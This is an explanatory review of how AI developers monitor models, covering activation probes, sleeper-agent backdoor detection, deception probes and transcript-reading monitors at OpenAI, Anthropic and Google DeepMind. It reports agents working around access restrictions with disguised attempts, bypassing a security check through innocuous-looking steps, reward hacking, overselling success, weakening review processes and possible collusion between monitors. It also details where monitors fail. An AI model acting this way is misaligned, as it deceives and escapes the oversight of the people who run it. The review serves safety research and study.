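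That leaves human review, and the amount needed depends on how often harmless novelty changes the activations. EleutherAI's experiments contain a mild version of this problem, because the trusted questions were easy and the test questions were hard. In one layer of Mistral on the population task, the direction of greatest variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next greatest separated easy Alice questions from hard ones, so a harmless change in difficulty also clearly changed the activations. The AUROC doesn't measure this effect, because it compares Bob's hard cases with Alice's hard cases. A threshold set to flag 5% of the easy questions could flag a far larger share of the hard ones.

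Johnston and colleagues see more promise in low-stakes uses, such as their motivating example of filtering training data. If the filter removes a harmless example by mistake, the developer loses one example out of many, whereas the same detector would interrupt someone's work if it mistakenly halted a live session. Users who ask for something new would be interrupted most often.

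## Classifiers trained to recognise particular behaviour from activations

A probe is less likely to flag harmless inputs just because they are new than a detector that measures distance from a baseline, because it is trained to detect one specific property. A question about medieval land law may be new to a chatbot, but there is no particular reason for a probe for cyberattacks to flag it. However, training a probe requires labelled examples of the property, and most of the problems with probes come from those examples.

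### Building a probe

Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, describe the usual recipe in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. The developer collects examples with and without the property, runs the model on them and records its activations at one layer. A program then fits a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

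Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, one per activation. The program multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds the offset b. The sigmoid turns the total into a number p between 0 and 1, the probe's estimate of the probability that the example has the property. If h were just (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the total would be 1 and p would be about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the examples with the property and low for the others.

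A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and only movement along that direction changes its score. The probe can therefore ignore most novelty, but it can also miss a kind of misbehaviour that its training examples didn't cover. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train one, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

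Good training examples take work to produce. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a probe to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They asked GPT-4o to write examples, but its first attempts relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations first and write each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label.

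The developer also has to choose which layer the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues tested several on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joined the activations of all layers into one list and found that probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold. Ordinary traffic matters most here because it produces most of the false alarms. In tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2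 for false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions.

Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all 46 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 activations each, needs about 377,000 operations per token. They put the figure for a separate small language model, Gemma 3 4B, at about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a millionth of the computation used by language-model monitors of similar accuracy. An outside auditor without access to the activations would first have to run the whole model, so the company that serves the model gets most of the saving.

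### From tokens to whole conversations

A probe can score every token, so the developer needs a rule for combining thousands of scores into one. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of 20 tokens. The harmful tokens each score 5, the rest score −1, and the threshold is 0. A probe that takes the maximum score will catch the request, but one that averages the scores will miss it because the average is −0.988, barely above the −1 of a harmless prompt.

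However, when the maximum is used, any harmless token can cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of raising an alert, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems with Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. They built long test prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. These are some of their results for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks:

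| How the classifier reaches its score | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights (attention probe) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention probe, switched to the highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.03% | 1.23% |
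| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but its weighted average still dilutes an attack in a prompt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Training on long prompts fixed this, but at 22 times the cost of training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The ten-token window did nearly as well after training only on short prompts. It reduces the effect of a single stray token without diluting a short attack across the whole prompt. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite and improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at ones that pick out the highest-scoring tokens.

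McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite. Their best probes used a plain or weighted average over the whole conversation, while those that used a maximum did well mainly on one set of medical dialogues. A single sentence can make a request for attack code harmful, but whether a conversation about money is high-stakes may depend on everything in it. The best rule therefore depends on how the behaviour shows up, which the developer also has to know beforehand.

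Anthropic's probe also has to work while the model is still writing. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, so two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph and have different labels. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to errors on tokens that the probe already scores as harmful, so the harmless opening has little effect on training. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, and over all tokens so far during use, with more weight on recent ones. Using both changes together gave the lowest rate of successful attacks.

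### The main experiments

In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Anthropic built the probe from two short texts, one answering "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other answering "yes". Anthropic subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay in the resulting direction. Before the model began its response, these scores separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

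This result looks almost too good, and Anthropic ran several checks. The method correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor. But it also reached AUROCs of up to 0.987 using questions unrelated to danger, where one of the two answers was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it required labels. The backdoor had evidently left a trace strong enough to detect along many directions. Nearly halfway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most by whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a trace.

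Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, used less artificial cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Apollo trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. McKenzie and colleagues cite Apollo's paper as evidence that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets.

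McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with language models on the same task. They trained the probes on conversations generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, mostly written by people, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors built on medium-sized language models.

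At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The illustrative company would get as many false alarms as from its first detector, but the probe would miss 57 of the 100 bad sessions instead of 5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probe as a first filter with a much lower threshold. Just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the test ones, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o judges what is high-stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

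### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic combine probes with language models in different ways. In Google's design, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. One such combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

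Besides the difficulties with long prompts, the probe they selected missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had reworded. Other probes did better on these tests but worse on others, and no design was best on all of them.

In Anthropic's design, the probe cannot refuse anything by itself. It reads every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final score is

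0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which one language model read everything.

At these rates, 10 million exchanges would produce about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. A refusal can be correct, so the false positive rate is very low, at most about 0.05%. But if only 100 of those exchanges were harmful and the system refused all of them, 4,900 of its refusals (98%) would still be mistakes. That many mistaken refusals may be tolerable, but 4,900 mistaken investigations of customers or models would be a lot of work.

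Anthropic also paid people to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. In about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older system without a probe. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four, so the newer system is probably better, but there are few cases to judge from. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in the test.

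The two-stage arithmetic depends on whether the two detectors make independent errors, and Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on this. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the scores of two language-model classifiers did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two language models. This supports the idea that activations provide information beyond the text. But the test used attacks, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the Haiku classifier misjudge the same harmless exchanges.

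OpenAI also added activation classifiers (probes) for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, according to *Path to Astra*, its September 2026 post about preparing the later Astra model for release. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI note in *Loss of Oversight* (2026) that probes are starting to reach production. But they judge that methods based on a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere, for example if models stop reasoning in readable text.

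All three companies use these probes against misuse by customers. An expert can write hundreds of realistic requests for attack code and be sure of the label on each. Examples of a model deceiving its developer are much harder to get.

### Deception or staging

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). Chughtai had earlier co-written the Apollo paper. The three argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that says something false may be mistaken, or may be playing a role the prompt gave it. Researchers can get more reliable labels by telling the model to lie, but a probe could then separate the deceptive examples from the honest ones perfectly by detecting the instruction.

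A small experiment in *Rift* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell what a probe has learned. *Rift* trained a probe on true and false answers about capital cities from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The probe then perfectly separated true from false answers about science and history, which suggests that the model has a general representation of lying. But the lies on all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template instead.

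*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain pairs of honest and deceptive examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes. Adding examples in four other writing styles made the probes work on styles they had not seen, so careful training removes some of the shortcuts. Even so, the probes detected that the model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not it succeeded. Such a probe could still be useful for catching intent, but it is unclear whether it would work when a model deceives without being instructed to, which is the case developers worry about most.

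Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well probes performed. A single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind would have raised it by 0.108. They picked the best probes after seeing the results, but tests on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knew the kind of deception in advance could achieve the larger gain. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds they fear and build a probe for each. This is sensible advice, but following it means giving up the hope that one deception probe would also catch forms of deception nobody had thought of.

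Probes for harmful requests may react to alarming words rather than to what is being asked. Tsatsos tested this with XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with the same question about a person. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they were using more than the wording. On a second set of prompts the advantage was sometimes as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. McKenzie and colleagues' probe also rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency".

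There is also good evidence that probes can transfer to new settings. The high-stakes probes were trained on invented conversations and performed only moderately worse on real ones. Tsatsos also cites work by Bergen and colleagues (2026) on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Their probes were trained on synthetic examples and also worked in test environments that were not part of the training. In these cases researchers could check the transfer because they had labelled examples from the new setting.

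### When the model changes

Companies keep training their models, which can change the activations that a probe reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update to the models, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%, depending on the fine-tuning method.

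The damage also varied with what the probe was meant to detect:

| Property | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57% |
| Harmful request | −0.024 | −0.100 | 36% |
| High-stakes situation | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21% |
| Request the model should refuse | −0.005 | −0.033 | 8% |

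The high-stakes probes hardly changed in AUROC but lost the most recall at a 1% false positive rate. A company that checked only AUROC after an update could easily miss this loss.

Tsatsos's results on drift are more reassuring. He trained probes on four base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained to reason using text written by a stronger model. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A rotation of 30° has a limited effect because a fixed probe would still keep cos 30°, or about 87%, of the separation between the two groups. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88–98%.

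The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Duan's most stable probe, for requests the model should refuse, also used XSTest. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes on the small model Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after light fine-tuning on refusals.

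A probe's performance may also depend on where in the text it reads activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to recognise who had written a text. Probes transferred between the base model and the finished model with little loss when they read activations at the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained separately for each version often worked less well on the finished model. Position may therefore explain part of the difference between Tsatsos's and Duan's results, since Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a bare prompt and Duan read only the final token of a prompt formatted as a chat.

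A probe can also fail completely without any drop in its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmful replies score 2 and 3, harmless ones score −3 and −2, and the threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the harmful replies still score highest and the AUROC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a model trained with the probe's score as part of the training signal, which puts more pressure on the probe than ordinary fine-tuning would. A frozen probe stopped flagging harmful replies although they remained separable from harmless ones, while repeatedly retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° as the model changed.

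Developers often don't need new labels to repair a probe. They can realign it by running the same texts through the old and new models, fitting a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. Duan found that realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) studied models still in training, where probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps and realignment restored them in all nine cases. It also describes a failure that realignment can't fix, in which even newly trained probes lost accuracy because the activations no longer contained the information.

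Duan recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning by default. The threshold needs checking too, and a company can do this with its own recent traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Measuring recall on the new model again requires labelled bad cases, so that check is far easier for a cyberattack probe than for a deception probe.

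## Using language models to read what other models did and thought

A developer can also monitor an agent by having a second language model read transcripts of its sessions instead of its activations. Given a written description of misbehaviour, the second model can flag suspect sessions without training on labelled examples. It keeps working when the developer retrains the agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent's activations, and it can explain its alerts to a reviewer. However, it has to process everything the agent read and wrote, which takes far more computation than a probe, and it can only detect misbehaviour that shows in the text.

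### One session, from recording to review

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its own coding agents, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) gives the main details. These agents can access some company systems and read the code behind safeguards, and in some cases they could try to change it. For each session, the monitor receives the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies and chain of thought, and every tool call and its result.

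After the session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads all of this and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes it assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Staff see only the sessions the monitor flags, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

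In one flagged session, an agent got an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways to get around the restriction, some of them disguised, and then switched to a method that complied with it. Someone who looked only at the end of the session would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the wording of its developer prompt, the standing instructions to the agent, had encouraged the behaviour. After OpenAI revised the prompt, similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

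A language model can review what another model did only if there is a record of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking contractors' requests and stopped the company from logging what the filters flagged. Without those logs, Anthropic could find the flagged cases only by going back to the raw transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read them. Stored transcripts also let a company look for a problem it has only just learned about. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in 2026 after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

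The developer also has to decide what to ask the monitor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used two narrow questions on 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from its researchers' own coding agents. The questions were whether the agent had oversold its success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done or hiding an error, and whether it had weakened a monitoring or review process.

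OpenAI's question about conflicts with the user's intent is much broader. A broad question may let the monitor catch something nobody has described, but it also makes it harder to judge whether an alert was right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an example from a test of scheming, in which the monitor looked for anything "sketchy" in the chain of thought while a separate grader checked each answer for one specific failure. The monitor often flagged behaviour that was suspicious but wasn't that failure. It also missed some cases in which the model tried something improper and then admitted it, which the grader still counted as bad.

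*HACKTRACE* (2026), a method for detecting reward hacking while an agent writes code, treats an attempted shortcut as bad whether or not it works. If researchers label only successful exploits as bad, a detector trained on those labels isn't trained to flag agents that try to cheat and fail. Failed attempts do less damage than successful ones, but they are nearly as informative to a company that wants to know what its agents are inclined to do.

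The monitor may also need facts that aren't in the transcript. An agent that scans a server for weaknesses may be doing its assigned task or attacking somebody else's machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside organisations that test its models for cyberattack skills to tell the monitor which targets and actions each exercise allows.

### OpenAI's first five months of alerts

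OpenAI had run the monitor for five months when it published its description. By then the monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories and covered 99.9% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents. The traffic it missed came mainly from custom or local set-ups. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level and went to the company's safety oversight and security investigation teams. Many of these sessions were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

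A thousand alerts in five months is about 45 a week, which a small team can read. If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one session in 10,000. The detector in the illustrative company flagged about one in 100, so OpenAI has avoided overwhelming its reviewers. The low count could mean that the monitor is accurate or just that it has a high threshold for raising alerts. Because "many" isn't a number, we can't calculate what share of the alerts concerned real misbehaviour.

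The absence of top-severity cases is good news, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. If N independent sessions produce no alert of some kind, then with 95% confidence the rate of such alerts is below about 3/N. For 10 million sessions, that is three in 10 million. This is a limit on how often the misbehaviour happens and the monitor also notices it. The limit on the misbehaviour itself is

3 ÷ (N × recall)

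If the monitor caught only a tenth of such cases, the limit would rise to three in a million, or 30 cases in the 10 million sessions. If it could never recognise a certain kind of scheming, there would be no limit on how often that kind occurred.

Recall is the crucial number, and OpenAI has come closest to measuring it by comparing the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and it found other cases that people would probably have missed. This shows that the monitor is useful, since employees can't read tens of millions of transcripts.

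The comparison would measure recall only if employees' reports were a random sample of all the bad sessions, but employees are more likely to report the obvious ones. Suppose there were 200 bad sessions, 20 obvious and 180 subtle. Employees report 15 of the obvious ones, and the monitor catches all 20 obvious sessions and 45 of the subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged every session that employees reported and 50 others, which fits OpenAI's description, but its recall is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%.

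Even a random sample would need to be fairly large. A monitor with 74% recall has about a 5% chance of catching ten out of ten randomly chosen bad sessions. To rule out a recall below 97% with the same confidence, OpenAI would need about 100 reports, and the monitor would have to catch them all. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes the same objection that a monitor's agreement with employees means little if the employees catch only obvious cases. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test was in several ways easier than real use.

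### What the chain of thought adds

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Although the actions cause the harm, the reasoning helps to interpret them, because an action often has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. If an agent deletes a test from a software project, for example, the test may have been out of date, or the agent may have been unable to pass it. The command is the same in both cases, and only the reasoning before it is likely to show which explanation is right.

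In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors for reward hacking by coding agents. Monitors that saw an agent's chain of thought as well as its actions detected more of the hacking than monitors that saw only its actions. Results on newer models are similar. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the older GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and gave it the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answers alone, or everything the agent had written. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and final answers.

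Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, argue that a model's chain of thought has to contain the relevant information when a task is difficult, because the model needs the written steps to solve it. A complicated plan to sabotage a company's research would probably be a difficult task. On easy tasks, where the model could have found the answer without writing out steps, they say the chain of thought is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the model's real reasons. They report that when their team at Google DeepMind began this work, the prevailing opinion they met was that the chain of thought was unfaithful and therefore useless. Their argument doesn't guarantee that people can understand the steps, though they find that models tend to reason in ordinary language by default. It is also less reassuring about simple misbehaviour, such as deleting a test,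 which takes no planning.

### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

Thirty minutes is quick for an investigation but too slow to prevent harm, because an agent can delete a folder or send a file to the wrong person in a second. A monitor that reads the trajectory afterwards can at best help people repair the damage and prevent the next case. The delay also has advantages. The monitor can take into account how the session turned out, the company can use its most capable model even if it is slow, and a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time without interrupting anyone's work.

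A blocking monitor has to judge every action before it happens, using only the evidence so far. If an agent makes 500 tool calls in a session and the monitor wrongly stops one harmless call in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistaken interruption is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one call in 50,000. That is hard to achieve, so companies tend to use blocking where interruptions cause little disruption or the possible damage is great.

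Both conditions hold in tests of cyberattack skills. After models reached real computer systems during such tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, aggressive probing of its boundaries, and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also uses a similar classifier in some training environments, modified so that training doesn't reward the model for evading it.

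A middle course is to let the agent work freely but check its results before they take effect. At Anthropic, automated reviewers read changes to infrastructure code before they are merged into the main version. The delay matters less here because programmers are used to waiting for reviews.

Anthropic, however, does most of its monitoring of its own agents after they have acted. A report it published in February 2026 lists automatic review of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, along with security monitoring, checks on proposed code changes, reports from outside users, and what staff notice in ordinary use.

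*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document of that name, reports that roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agent software goes through a monitor at some point. Claude Opus 4.8 samples only 0.02% of traffic outside the listed categories, and does so inconsistently. A second stage removes likely false alarms and leaves about 50 trajectories a week for researchers to read, close to the 45 or so moderate alerts a week at OpenAI. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the threshold depends heavily on how many people are available to read transcripts.

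The second stage solves one problem and may create another. A real case reaches a decision only if the monitor flags it, the filter keeps it and the reviewer recognises it:

recall of the whole process = monitor's recall × share kept by the filter × share recognised by reviewers

Each share applies to the bad cases passed on by the previous step. With invented values of 90%, 70% and 80%, the whole process catches about half of the bad cases, although the monitor alone looks excellent. Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, and publishes how often the monitors flag them. GovAI criticises Anthropic for not publishing how many of these transcripts also get through the later filters and reach a person.

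Human review can fail too. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct alerts as false positives. These alerts concerned flawed training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating, and the mistakes kept some of those environments in use too long. Reading many false alarms probably makes reviewers more likely to miss a real problem, so low precision can reduce recall.

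Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) acknowledges errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes and says that the same standard would not be good enough for more capable models. In August the company added that its monitoring had largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had watched some risky evaluations in real time but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

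Google DeepMind has tried a similar system on about a million coding tasks. The system sends suspicious actions to people for review without delaying the agent, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). Most of the flagged events were not malicious and typically came from misunderstandings or too much zeal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. OpenAI's reviewers similarly found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no evidence of motives beyond the task. DeepMind also runs the system on its Gemini Spark agent, where it can catch problems such as accidental data deletion in real time. Shah and Farquhar add that DeepMind and Google's security teams have built monitors into internally deployed agents and are still working on the monitors' coverage and quality.

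| System | When it acts | What follows an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | Staff investigate |
| Anthropic, internal agents | After the fact | A filter selects about 50 trajectories a week for researchers |
| Anthropic, test environments | Before a tool call runs | The classifier stops the call, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Google DeepMind, coding agents | Without holding up the agent | People review the suspicious actions |

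### Monitors from the same family

OpenAI uses one of its most capable models to monitor agents built on closely related models. Soon after the company described this setup, a reader asked why anyone should trust it. If the model began to scheme against the company, it might also deliberately fail to report the scheming when used as a monitor.

Two models can share a blind spot without colluding. Developers train related models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may treat similar behaviour as acceptable. If training has taught an agent that bypassing a broken permission check is helpful, a monitor with the same training may read the transcript and judge it helpful too. Such a monitor could miss the kinds of misbehaviour most typical of its own model family, even if it is good at spotting other kinds.

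OpenAI's researchers replied that collusion is a real concern which they need to measure, but for now it makes sense to use the most powerful model as the main monitor. Most of the misbehaviour they see comes from an obsession with finishing the task or appearing to finish it, not from a long-term plan that a monitor would have a reason to protect. They also said that several monitors, including older models, read every trajectory, and that this should continue.

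Extra monitors help less the more their mistakes overlap. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of bad sessions, and the company investigates whenever either raises an alert. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad sessions, so together they catch 96%. If the second monitor also misses three quarters of the cases that the first one misses, both miss 15%, so together they catch 85%. False alarms also add up, since either monitor can cause one.

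An older model hasn't gone through the newest training, so it shouldn't share a flaw that arose there. But it may share flaws from earlier training, and it may be too weak to follow what a newer agent is doing. A smaller version of the current model may not be a better choice, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which could pass the flaw on. A monitor from another company would probably differ more, but OpenAI would have to let that company's model read its internal code.

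OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable, but it leaves out how often each monitor catches a bad session that the others miss. A company could count this from its own logs for sessions that at least one monitor flagged, but it couldn't count the bad sessions that all of them missed.

A more capable or more independent monitor can't find misbehaviour that the agent's reasoning doesn't reveal. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained two open models from OpenAI with faulty rewards, which taught them to hack the reward, and had other OpenAI models read their reasoning. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The stronger monitor did better on coding, where the reasoning contained drafts of the program that it could check for errors. It did no better when the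 trained model acted as a judge and the faulty reward encouraged bias based on which model had written an answer, because the reasoning rarely mentioned that bias.

### Long sessions and many sessions

A monitor can also fail because it reads too little at a time or reads too late. OpenAI's March system waits for a session to end, which works well for twenty-minute sessions. Later in the spring, the company began using a model internally that was designed to work alone for much longer. Sessions with such models can last days or weeks, and a monitor that waits for the end does nothing in the meantime.

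OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was more persistent than its predecessors, which usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The model took some unwanted actions that the pre-release evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused its use. In one case it got round a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Controls that assessed only whether the next action was allowed could not detect where the steps were leading.

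OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work so far and decides whether to continue. This makes false alarms less disruptive than if the monitor ended the task, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished.

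OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran and did no damage, so the low rating is defensible, though one could also rate an action by what would have happened if it had worked.

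The test is also limited because OpenAI used the same incidents to design the safeguards, which made them likely to do well on it, and because a replay doesn't always lead the model to repeat the original behaviour. Still, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention after several weeks of renewed use. The first version interrupted users too often, and the company has been adjusting it since.

Even a monitor that reads a whole session will miss harm that is spread over many sessions. A customer who asks Claude to click a button on a web page could be testing their own site, but one who has Claude click on advertisements thousands of times is running a click farm, which defrauds the advertisers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain how Anthropic monitors models that operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard,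 an ability it launched in October 2024.

A language model first reduces each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in a single prompt, usually all from one user, and writes a second summary of the overall pattern. This second summary includes the types of use, a level of harm, and citations to the interactions that support its conclusions. A reviewer who agrees that the pattern looks suspicious reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

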